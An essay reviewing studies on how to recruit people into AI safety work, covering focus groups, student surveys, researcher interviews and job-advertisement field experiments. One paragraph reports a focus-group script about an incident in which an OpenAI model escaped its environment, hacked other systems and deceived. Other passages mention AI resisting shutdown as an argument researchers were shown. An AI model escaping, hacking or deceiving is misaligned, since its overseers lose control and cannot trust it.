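Studies that present one message at a time suggest that warnings of catastrophe do have an effect. Neuroscience News describes three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, that used news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, focusing on its immediate harms or emphasising its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the result to Hoes and Gilardi, the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about the harms AI already causes. A recruiter can therefore talk about extinction without making listeners care less about discrimination or lost jobs, at least in the short run.

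Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four short explanations of why AI might be dangerous. The explanations were an appeal to expert opinion, an account of how AI systems can take their goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, and a story about a gradual loss of human control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. The differences between the explanations were not statistically significant, but with about 25 readers for each, the study could have detected only a large difference.

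Wilson's pilot had no control group, and 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives. Also, most people will say a warning worried them if they are asked right after reading it. The pilot is interesting because its four texts were about whether the danger is real, and none required readers to accept longtermism first.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans used dials to record their reactions to a script as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

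For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that the earlier groups had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible, though people also mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

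These were different people, and the script had changed in other ways too. It now included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a stronger argument about dehumanisation had replaced a weak one about AI making people stupid. Engagious gives no numbers, but the change it considers decisive was factual. Alexander thought recruiters should leave out the distant future so that the argument would be about whether the danger is real, and doubt about that does seem to have been the main obstacle in these groups.

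Participants in the July groups backed all six of the safety policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. But supporting a law required almost no effort or sacrifice from them, and a recruit who doubts the danger has little reason to choose AI safety over an easier or better-paid job.

### Unaware or put off?

Everyone in these studies had to read the message, but most people outside a survey never see it. Many potential recruits may therefore not know that the work or the movement exists. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022) studied this at New York University in April 2022 and published the results as *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*.

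About 41% of the 938 students analyzed said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 7.4% could explain it accurately when asked. All the students then read a one-page introduction to the movement. The researchers classed about 83 of them (8.8%) as very sympathetic. These students agreed with the introduction, wanted to learn more, and scored highly on two scales that measure concern for distant others and for effectiveness.

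| Students | Very sympathetic | Everyone else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could explain effective altruism | 12 | 57 | 69 |
| Could not | 71 | 798 | 869 |

Among very sympathetic students, about six did not already understand what effective altruism was for every one who did. Of the 69 students who could explain effective altruism, about three-quarters agreed with the introduction and eight disagreed. On these figures, lack of knowledge keeps many more NYU students from becoming effective altruists than informed disagreement does.

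The survey could still have missed some students' aversion to effective altruism. A student who walked out of her first meeting might not be able to define the movement, and the researchers would then have counted her as not knowing about it. Another 10.6% of the students, about 100 people, gave vague or partly right explanations, and some of them may have encountered the movement and lost interest. Caviola and colleagues say their survey was not designed to find out whether outreach puts students off. The introduction also dealt with basic EA principles, so students could agree with it without accepting the longtermist case for AI safety.

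The survey took place seven months before FTX collapsed, but that scandal doesn't seem to have made effective altruism widely known. An October 2023 poll, reported in the audio series The Nonlinear Library, estimated that about 16% of American adults would claim to have heard of the movement. The estimate fell to 3% after the pollsters checked whether people had really heard of it, and to about 1% on a stricter test.

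Telling more people about the movement helps only if some of them act, and few of the NYU students did. Nearly 43% said they could imagine changing careers to do the most good. About 250 said they wanted to sign up for an EA newsletter, but only 22 clicked the link when the researchers offered it. Only two people with NYU email addresses signed up in that period, though others may have used private addresses. The 80,000 Hours newsletter got 17 sign-ups.

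The students who already knew about the movement may also have been the most willing to act. The figures imply that all 12 of the very sympathetic students who could explain effective altruism said they could imagine changing careers, compared with 43 of the 71 who couldn't explain it. Perhaps people who care enough to change their lives look for others who do, or perhaps learning about the movement made the students more willing to change careers. However, only three of the 22 who clicked on the newsletter link already knew what effective altruism was.

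One commenter estimated what share of its potential recruits at leading English-speaking universities the movement had already reached. The share was about an eighth if 5% of very sympathetic students would take major action, a sixteenth if 10% would, and most of them if fewer than 1% would. Nobody knows the true percentage. Another commenter thought that most members of EA university clubs drift away into careers that do little good. Ignorance of the ideas or aversion to them would not explain these losses, since the members know the ideas and presumably agree with them.

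The survey was less encouraging for AI safety. The students read that some experts think uncontrolled AI could cause human extinction this century, and rated the case for prioritising AI safety 3.9 out of 7 for plausibility. Of seven kinds of career, they were most interested in reducing extreme poverty and least interested in reducing risk from AI. Science and engineering students were more interested in AI careers than other students were (a correlation of 0.23), so the university-wide average understates interest among the people most able to do technical work.

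Students who agreed with effective altruism were only slightly more likely to find the AI argument plausible. The correlation was 0.15, so agreement accounted for about 2% of the variation in views on AI. Religious students also found the argument slightly more plausible, and conservative students were slightly more interested in AI careers, whereas students very sympathetic to effective altruism leaned liberal. Recruiting AI safety researchers only from among students who like effective altruism will miss many who would take the danger seriously.

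Two other results suggest that the danger alone may not persuade people. After reading Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, 482 students put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Almost half of them did not agree that reducing existential risk was among the most important global problems, although by Nanda's argument a far smaller probability should have been enough. Many may have copied a number they had just read without really believing it, but a recruiter who quotes a frightening probability could get the same agreement without belief.

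The students also rated how much each of several goals would excite them about joining the EA community. Improving the very long-term future scored 4.9 out of 7, and reducing the risk of human extinction scored 4.5. Longtermism's unpopularity in the Rethink Priorities studies would suggest the reverse. Age may partly explain the difference, since younger respondents in those studies disliked longtermism less. The wording may also matter, because the NYU question presented a better future as a goal without using the word "longtermism" or claiming that the future should be a key moral priority.

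## Studies of how AI researchers respond to safety arguments

Most of the New York students would need years of training before they could do technical work on AI safety. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, already have many of the skills. Several people have asked these researchers what they think of the safety arguments. Most of this evidence dates from 2022, when it was easier to think of dangerous AI as remote.

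### Eight introductions to AI safety

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a pilot study in which about 28 researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. Gates and Burns chose the researchers at random from people who had published at three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

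| Author and subject | Overall rank | Place in the reading order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Steinhardt, on ways of thinking about future AI systems | 1 | 3 |
| Vael Gates, on what AI researchers think about the risks | 2 | 7 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| John Schulman, on common arguments about alignment | 4 | 8 |
| Stuart Russell, on the basic worry about alignment | 5 | 1 or 2 |
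| Paul Christiano, on current alignment research | 6 | 6 |
| Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | 7 | 5 |
| Joseph Carlsmith, on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8 | 4 |

Gates and Burns concluded that AI researchers prefer technical pieces written by and for people like themselves to philosophical ones. Effective altruists tend to like the three pieces that the researchers liked least, as do Gates and Burns. Recruiters who share their own favourites may therefore choose pieces that appeal less to researchers, which fits Zabel's suspicion that recruiters assume other people are like them.

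The pieces differed in too many ways to tell what determined their ranking. Participants could see the authors' names. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell were established AI researchers, while Cotra worked for a foundation and Carlsmith is a philosopher. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of sceptics' objections, includes the complaint that many leading safety researchers don't write code and so aren't qualified to judge the risk. One commenter suggested repeating the pilot with the names swapped.

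Cotra and Carlsmith may also have been the most direct about extinction, while Steinhardt barely mentioned alignment. But Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, spent a whole talk on alignment and existential risk and still came second. So researchers don't always reject the subject, or an outsider who raises it. Gates had the advantage of talking about researchers like the participants and their own objections. The participants also knew that Gates was running the study and hadn't paid them yet, though Gates thought they seemed happy to be critical.

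All participants went through the pieces in the same order, and the three lowest-rated came directly after the highest-rated. Participants who had just enjoyed Steinhardt's piece might have rated Carlsmith's lower by comparison. By the time they reached Gates's talk, they had spent about two and a half hours getting used to the topic.

With so few participants, small differences in ratings could easily be due to chance. The average rating for liking was 5.7 out of 7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates. A commenter calculated that a gap this large would appear 29% of the time even if researchers in general liked the two equally. The commenter wrongly treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups of people, but Gates and Burns reported no significance tests.

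Even a reliable ranking might not help recruiters much, because people can easily like a piece that doesn't challenge them. One commenter guessed that the typical researcher would read Steinhardt's piece and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real research field and why people worry about it. Another pointed out that an article that didn't mention AI risk could have ranked first. Gates agreed that they had no data on what people thought or did afterwards.

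A gentler introduction could also attract people to safety topics that have little to do with catastrophe. But someone who starts thinking about future AI because of Steinhardt may be more willing to hear about extinction risk a year later.

### Gates's 97 interviews

Gates had already collected some evidence on lasting effects. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid.

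Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, roughly a dozen people, said it led them to do something new at work. These shares are high for one conversation, but the respondents were answering the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. "Something new" could mean anything from reading a paper to changing research topic.

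Gates asked 55 of the researchers whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. The share among all the researchers was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested usually said that they had other priorities and skills, or that they would want to see examples of the problem in existing systems. None of the people who later reported doing something new had said they were interested.

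The best predictor of concern was whether someone expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. People who thought it would never arrive were rarely worried, and those who expected it sooner were more interested in alignment research. Age and whether someone worked in industry or at a university made little difference.

Researchers who accepted the arguments tended to have stronger publication records and to work at higher-ranked universities (the correlation with university rank was 0.37, among 67 people). Gates examined dozens of relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the correlations are probably due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the arguments put off the most accomplished researchers in particular.

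Neither argument depends on the value of future lives, so the researchers had little reason to object to longtermism. The interviews suggest that arguments that don't rely on longtermism can hold researchers' attention and sometimes change their minds. The interviews can't show whether a longtermist argument would have done worse, because Gates didn't try one.

### Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

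In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, described what he had learned from informally trying different pitches in 100 to 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with other doctoral students. He found them more open to the subject than he had expected, but they disliked alarmism. When he began with existential risk, they were less likely to take him seriously. Some thought he was seeking attention, or trying to use an enormous harm to make a tiny probability seem important.

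Hobbhahn thinks they reacted this way because they couldn't picture how AI would cause extinction. He feels the same scepticism when someone claims that overusing fertiliser will end civilisation. More people were interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what happens inside a neural network. Detailed explanations of how today's methods might go wrong also usually worked well. One of his two examples is Cotra's, although the participants in the pilot ranked her essay seventh. Perhaps people receive her argument better from a fellow researcher who can answer questions.

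Even people who agreed that AI safety was a serious problem rarely changed what they did. Doctoral students have to publish, and they knew that safety was not an established academic field. Some preferred to describe their existing research as safety work. Hobbhahn stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worry, then suggested a step close to the listener's own research. For example, someone who trained AI systems by rewarding them might study how to design the rewards.

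Both his pitch and AI improved during the years he was having these conversations, so he can't be sure how much the technical opening helped. A reader who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 other academics agreed with most of his account but thought the best argument depended on the listener's politics. Conservative academics were often surprisingly interested in the fate of many future generations, the premise Nanda would leave out. Psychologists and biologists who study human values asked this reader whether people in AI safety would respect their expertise. The answer was "probably not", because the field valued technical knowledge so highly, a problem that changing the moral argument would not solve.

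### Field's survey of 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe), Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Of those, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. People already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Field also warns that AI is moving so fast that survey results from a few years ago may no longer hold.

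Field also ran a randomised test, giving each participant one of four short texts. These were Russell's piece from the pilot, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants found Russell's text the most plausible. Their beliefs moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but the shift wasn't statistically significant and didn't differ significantly between texts. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only large differences.

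These people spent less than five minutes reading, whereas Gates talked to each researcher for most of an hour. A conversation in which the listener can raise objections may have more effect than a short text. Or people may overstate how much an interview changed them when the interviewer asks.

Many of the experts in Field's study didn't know the ideas behind the arguments. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

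However, the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, who would tend to know the term and to worry.

Familiarity with alignment seems to have grown. In 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it. In Field's later survey, about two-thirds of experts knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples and questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

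Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, whose respondents were much more engaged with AI's near- and medium-term effects on society than with existential risk. They tended to see current AI as normal technology and to worry about who was using it and how. But more of them worried about controlling or aligning future AI than about existential risk as such. A recruiter might therefore reach more researchers by talking about control.

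### Researchers who put present harms first

Many AI researchers have moral concerns of their own. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), academics who study AI were even more likely than the British public to want companies to get creators' explicit permission before training models on their work. Researchers in AI ethics study the harm that AI systems already do, such as treating some groups of people unfairly, and many of them reject effective altruism because they think it has the wrong priorities.

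Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on racial and gender bias in face analysis software, argued in *Wired* in December 2022 that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller cite her essay as a source of what they call the distraction argument. The argument is that focusing on improbable future catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from harms happening now, mostly to marginalised people.

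A pitch without longtermism probably wouldn't satisfy these critics. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't mention future generations, but the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson still called it "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Nearly all critics of that year's open letters on AI risk complained that the letters neglected the problems AI was already causing.

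*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) suggests why a shorter moral argument might not help. It describes the two camps as stereotypes that many people don't fit, but says the main difference between them is arguably how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see work on the problem as a waste, whether the lives at stake are present or future.

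The essay also lists grievances about how people in AI safety behave. Some had dismissed the ethics researchers' concerns as dumb. Others went to ethics conferences and asked people why they doubted the danger, so directly that it felt like an interrogation. Companies had fired some ethics researchers for raising concerns and then invested heavily in alignment. Another complaint was that alignment had been too successful at recruiting college students, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its framing drives most of them away.

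In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) come closest to claiming that effective altruism's framing deters researchers from AI safety work. They argue that treating AI safety as a matter of existential risk "may exclude" people who are committed to safe AI but approach it differently. They connect the focus on existential risk with effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism, and say this is particularly concerning to researchers who work on safe AI but don't share those outlooks.

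Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show how much AI safety work exists beyond existential risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including AI systems that resist correction. These proportions depend partly on the search, which included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and mostly left out the online forums and unreviewed papers where much work on existential risk appears.

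The review is good evidence that people can do research on safe AI without starting from the risk of extinction. But its 383 papers come only from people who did the research despite any discomfort with effective altruism, so it does not count those who stayed away. If the framing excluded these researchers from anything, it was from a community, its funding or its particular problems. Whether that is a loss to AI safety depends on whether they would have been willing to work on those problems.

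### What co-authorship can show

Roytburg and Miller measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers by looking at who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these 6,442 papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. If people from two groups of similar size paired up at random, the figure would be about 50%.

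The separation is real, but the 83% figure makes it look more clear-cut than it is. Some 51% of these authors had published work with both safety and ethics keywords, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted such people's collaborations. They also stress that the links between the camps depend on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from the way researchers collaborate in general.

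Roytburg and Miller suggest that disagreements such as the one over distraction underlie the separation, but co-authorship data can't show why people don't work together. Researchers mostly write papers with people who share their laboratory, methods and subject. Specialists in computer vision and specialists in translation might be just as separate without disliking each other. Someone who studies hiring discrimination may never have considered working on AI systems that deceive their developers, regardless of her views on longtermism.

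The data also leave out people like Nadia, because the network includes only people who have published on safety or ethics. A gap in co-authorship is a reason to investigate whether ethics researchers were deterred from safety work, but it can't show how many would otherwise have joined.

### What put researchers off

The most consistent complaint in these studies is that the arguments are speculative. Participants in the pilot wanted material that was "realistic" and based on empirical evidence, and some of Gates's interviewees asked for examples from existing systems. When Field asked what was wrong with the texts, one expert said the author extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another said there was no evidence, only drama. Hobbhahn's listeners had trouble imagining how AI would kill everyone.

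Participants in the pilot also disliked philosophical approaches, but they probably didn't mean moral philosophy. Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, describes the philosophical approach to AI safety as thinking about very advanced systems through thought experiments that seem implausible for current ones, whereas engineers start from problems they can already see. Carlsmith and Cotra both largely take the philosophical approach, so it is hard to tell whether readers dislike their style or dislike speculation.

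The evidence on unfamiliar authors is weaker. Participants in the pilot said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, and Field's experts found Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, the most plausible. But Russell came fifth in the pilot, three places below Gates. A well-known name may help an author get a hearing, though none of these studies varied the name while keeping the text the same.

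The studies show little sign that moral premises put researchers off, but they hardly tested this. Some people suspected Hobbhahn of using a huge harm to make up for a tiny probability, which was the closest thing to a moral objection outside AI ethics. AI researchers don't seem to reject unusual moral ideas out of hand. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some current or future AI systems may have a welfare that people should care about, and 21% disagreed.

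Some of the researchers who listened to Gates for an hour might still have lost interest in a course that opened with the far future. But leaving out the far future wouldn't give them the evidence they asked for or a research question close to their own.

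## Field experiments on moral and self-interested job advertisements

Economists have run experiments in which they send different versions of a job advertisement to randomly chosen people or places and count the real applications each version brings in. Sometimes they also track the new hires for a year or more. None of the trials described here is about AI safety, but they compare moral and selfish appeals by measuring what people do rather than asking their opinions. They also show that an advertisement can change how able the applicants are and how much they care about the work.

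### Service, challenge and career

*More Than Public Service* (Linos, 2018) reports a trial with the police department of Chattanooga, Tennessee. Linos randomly selected nearly 10,000 people from a list of about 22,000 registered voters and sent them postcards inviting them to apply. The postcards used four messages. Two appealed to public service, one by emphasizing service itself and the other by emphasizing an officer's impact. Of the other two, one stressed the challenge of the job and the other the prospect of a long-term career.

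The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) gives the share of each group that applied. The applicant numbers in the table are estimates based on the assumption that the four postcard groups were equal in size.

| Message | Share who applied | Approximate number of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No postcard | 0.21% | 25 |
| Service | 0.32% | 8 |
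| Impact | 0.44% | 11 |
| Career | 0.56% | 14 |
| Challenge | 0.60% | 15 |

People who got the challenge or career postcard were almost three times as likely to apply as people who got no postcard. Too few people applied to support Linos's conclusion that public service messages don't attract anyone who wouldn't have applied anyway. The impact message, one of the two service messages, doubled the application rate, though the increase was not statistically significant. The two personal messages brought in about 29 applicants and the two service messages about 19. If both kinds worked equally well, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five.

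According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool*, applicants who received a postcard scored as well on tests as those who hadn't, and were no more likely to drop out. With 73 applicants in all, the study could have detected only a large difference. Eight people who got postcards joined the force, at a cost of about $500 each. That is far too few recruits to tell which message produced better officers.

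The Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that runs trials for governments, tested similar messages in other American cities, and the most effective message varied by city. The best evidence for a self-interested appeal comes from Portland, Oregon, where one postcard said that officers wanted to give back to the communities that had supported them, and another gave the starting wage, $60,840, plus $5,000 in bonuses. Significantly more people applied or took the entrance exam after the postcard about pay, and the one about community may have put people off. In South Bend, Indiana, a message about identity did best, and in Tacoma, Washington, one about belonging did. The service message also worked in Tacoma, except with veterans.

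Linos argues that an advertisement works when it tells people something new and realistic that matters to the kind of person the employer wants. Everyone already knows that police officers serve the public. The Behavioral Insights Team adds that a department may already have reached everyone who wants the job for that reason. If this is right, the best pitch for AI safety depends on what the listener has already heard. A student who has spent a year in an EA group knows the argument about future generations, but she may not know that anyone would pay her to look for security holes in AI systems. A programmer at a bank might know roughly what AI jobs pay but never have heard the moral case.

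The Behavioral Insights Team also suggests that contacting people who have already shown an interest in public service may be particularly effective, but its trial in Fort Worth, Texas, is a reason to be careful with that advice. All 11,561 people on the mailing list had told the police department that they were interested. Of those who got no email, 3.4% applied, compared with 3.6% of those who got a service message and 4.0% of those who got a career message. These rates are many times higher than Chattanooga's, but most of the applicants would have applied anyway. The career message added at most 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while the best postcard in Chattanooga added 0.4. An AI safety programme that advertises to people who have already read about the field may likewise get many applications that the advertisement did little to cause.

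### Talent and concern for others

In 2010 the Zambian government was creating a new civil service job for health workers in remote villages, where charities and churches had relied largely on volunteers. Officials wanted skilled people, but worried that the promise of a career would attract applicants who cared little about their neighbours. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested this in 48 districts. Half the districts used a community poster, which offered the skills to prevent illness among "your family and neighbors". The other half used a career poster, which offered contact with medical experts and a route to better jobs, such as nurse or clinical officer.

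To find out what kind of people each poster attracted, the researchers had to ensure that recruits faced the same incentives once hired, so all recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities. As a check, they gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that named benefits of the job. When they arrived, recruits from the career districts put 38% more beans on career opportunities than the others. After the training, the two groups no longer differed.

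The table first compares the 1,585 applicants who came to an interview, then the people hired. The researchers scored applicants' concern for others by asking whether they saw themselves staying in the community and how closely its interests overlapped with their own.

| | Community poster | Career poster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants per health post | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Applicants' average exam score | 23.3 | 24.8 |
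| Applicants' concern for others | 2.51 | 2.34 |
| Recruits' average exam score | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| Recruits' concern for others | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Household visits per recruit in 18 months | 319 | 413 |

The career poster drew slightly fewer applicants, though that difference could easily be chance, and the applicants it drew had better exam results. They also seemed to care somewhat less about others, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either, so the paper's claim that career opportunities attract less prosocial applicants is stronger than its evidence supports. There was no such difference in concern for others among the people hired.

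Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits than those from the community districts and held nearly twice as many community meetings, although they worked similar hours. Their visits were just as long, and they were no more likely to quit. The number of women giving birth at health centres rose by 30% relative to the community districts. The share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower than the 21% in the community districts, though this result was borderline significant.

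Ashraf and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which talented people have better alternatives. In a simplified version that leaves out the effort of applying and the chance of rejection, someone applies if the job's career benefits plus her satisfaction from helping others are worth at least as much as her next best job. To use invented numbers, suppose that satisfaction runs from 0 to 10, and that the career benefits seem worth 2 to someone who reads the community poster and 4 to someone who reads the career poster.

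| Value of her next best job | Satisfaction needed to apply, community poster | Satisfaction needed to apply, career poster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 13 | 11, so nobody applies | 9 |

At each level of talent, the career poster attracts some people who care less than the community poster's applicants. But it also attracts the people in the bottom row, who would not have applied otherwise. They must care a great deal, because they give up something valuable to apply. An employer who can identify and hire them gets people who are more talented than anyone the community poster attracted and who care as much as its best applicants. An employer who picks at random from the whole pool may hire people who care less.

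The Zambian hiring panels picked for talent. An exam score among the top three for a health post raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, while a top-three score for concern raised it by 3 to 7. When the researchers simulated random selection, recruits from the career districts scored 2.46 for concern, compared with 2.54 in the community districts, a small difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

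Both posters mixed motives. The community poster appealed to status with its promise of being "a respected leader in your community", and the career poster still advertised a job whose purpose was to keep people healthy. The trial is strong evidence that emphasising a career can improve recruitment to work of obvious social value, but it doesn't show what would happen if a recruiter left out the social value.

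### What high pay tells applicants

A trial in Uganda had a different result. When the development organisation BRAC was recruiting women as village health promoters, Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied what BRAC told them about their likely earnings. One experiment, with 6,845 women, tested how the earnings figures changed their idea of the job. Another, with 4,863 potential applicants, tested how the figures affected who applied.

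The higher figures attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy. But they also led women to think the job did less good for the community, and made women with strong social motives less likely to apply. That was a loss, because Deserranno found that the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

Economists call this crowding out, meaning that a reward weakens people's moral motives or drives away the people who have them. The Ugandan women seem to have treated the pay as information about what sort of job it was, so they needn't have disliked money. Ashraf and colleagues note that the promoters' work was partly commercial and partly health promotion. Someone hearing about it for the first time could reasonably wonder whether it was a sales job, and high earnings would make that seem more likely. In Zambia, both posters came from the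 Ministry of Health and neither mentioned pay, and the chance to become a nurse gave readers no reason to doubt that the job was about health.

Other research on government jobs fits this explanation. Ashraf and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, in which higher salaries for civil service posts attracted candidates who were better qualified and no less concerned about others. Applicants presumably had a fair idea of what the government wanted them to do, and so learned little about its purpose from a higher salary.

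Some AI safety jobs resemble the Zambian job and others the Ugandan one. If a charity exists only to study how people might lose control of AI, applicants mostly take a large salary as a sign that it has generous donors. A safety team at an AI company belongs to a business that sells AI, and an applicant who already suspects that the team is there for show may take a very large salary as confirmation. The company could probably reduce that suspicion by saying exactly what the team does and what it can stop the company from doing. Deserranno's trial didn't test that remedy, but it suggests that high pay does the most harm when the purpose of the work is in doubt.

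In ordinary businesses, a moral appeal can attract more applicants. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) created a firm and hired real workers, gathering data on more than 1,100 job seekers. Corporate social responsibility, meaning a firm's efforts to do good beyond its business, raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. It also worked well when combined with higher wages.

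The Chattanooga and Hedblom results are compatible if what matters is telling people something they didn't know. Applicants already know that a police department serves the public, whereas a firm that does some good stands out from other firms. Applicants could also like working for a decent employer without accepting a theory about what they owed to strangers, so the Hedblom result is weak evidence about the longtermist pitch. It is evidence against the idea that any mention of doing good puts off ordinary job seekers.

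The effects after hiring are less clear. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni report an experiment with more than 3,000 workers in which 20% more employees shirked their main task when the firm introduced social responsibility. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse. In another field experiment, however, workers lied less to an employer that supported a good cause, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either result.

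Moral licensing might also work differently in AI safety, because the good deed is the job itself. A clerk whose employer gives to charity can neglect her typing without harming the charity, but an engineer who neglects her safety research is failing at the good she came to do. She might still feel she had already done her share if she took a large pay cut to join.

### Giving both kinds of reason

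Feiler, Tost and Grant (2012), in *Mixed reasons, missed givings*, found that university alumni were less likely to donate when an email emphasised both the benefits to others and the benefits to themselves. They propose that the mixture makes people notice an attempt to persuade them, which they then resist. The study concerned requests for donations, but a job advertisement that mentions the lives at stake, the salary and the interesting problems may meet the same resistance.

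Hedblom and colleagues found that social responsibility and wages strengthened each other's effects, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because people expect a job to pay. Applicants need to know the salary, so they won't suspect a trick when an advertisement mentions it. Donors don't expect to gain anything, so an email that offers them a selfish reason to give may make them question the sender's motives.

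If so, a recruiter can safely explain to Nadia what the work is for and then tell her what it pays. It would be riskier to tell her both that she should help save humanity and that doing so would greatly improve her reputation. Nobody in these trials was choosing a career, and a donation is a much smaller commitment, so this is advice about tone rather than a reason to hide any of the benefits.

### Trials with technical and professional staff

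*How to Attract Talent?* (Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at a large European technology company, a setting closer to the recruitment of machine learning engineers than that of village health workers or police officers. Over a year, the company's German unit posted each new science and engineering vacancy three times, once emphasising flexible working, once career advancement and once neither.

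The career version attracted more men to entry-level jobs. It also attracted more well-qualified applicants who suited the job, so the company invited more people to interview. The flexibility version attracted more men and women at entry level, but Fuchs and colleagues found only limited evidence that they were better candidates. Different self-interested appeals can therefore have different effects. An AI safety group that advertises remote work and short hours might get more applicants without getting more good ones, while one that explains how a new researcher could advance might do better. The trial had no moral version, so it doesn't show whether a moral appeal would have done better still.

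Discouraging information about a job can also improve the applicant pool. The economist Delfino varied the messages that a national programme in Britain sent to potential social workers. When men were told that past workers had not been very effective, more men applied, the male applicants were better, and the programme hired and kept more talented men. Delfino's survey evidence suggests that the information changed how talented applicants rated their chances compared with less talented ones. Strong candidates may want a job more if they believe few people succeed in it.

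AI safety recruiters could try something similar without exaggerating, by saying that the central problems are unsolved and that many clever people have made little progress on them. This message would resemble the challenge postcard in Chattanooga. But it might also discourage good people who doubt themselves, and Delfino's result concerns men entering a mostly female profession, so recruiters should test the message before relying on it.

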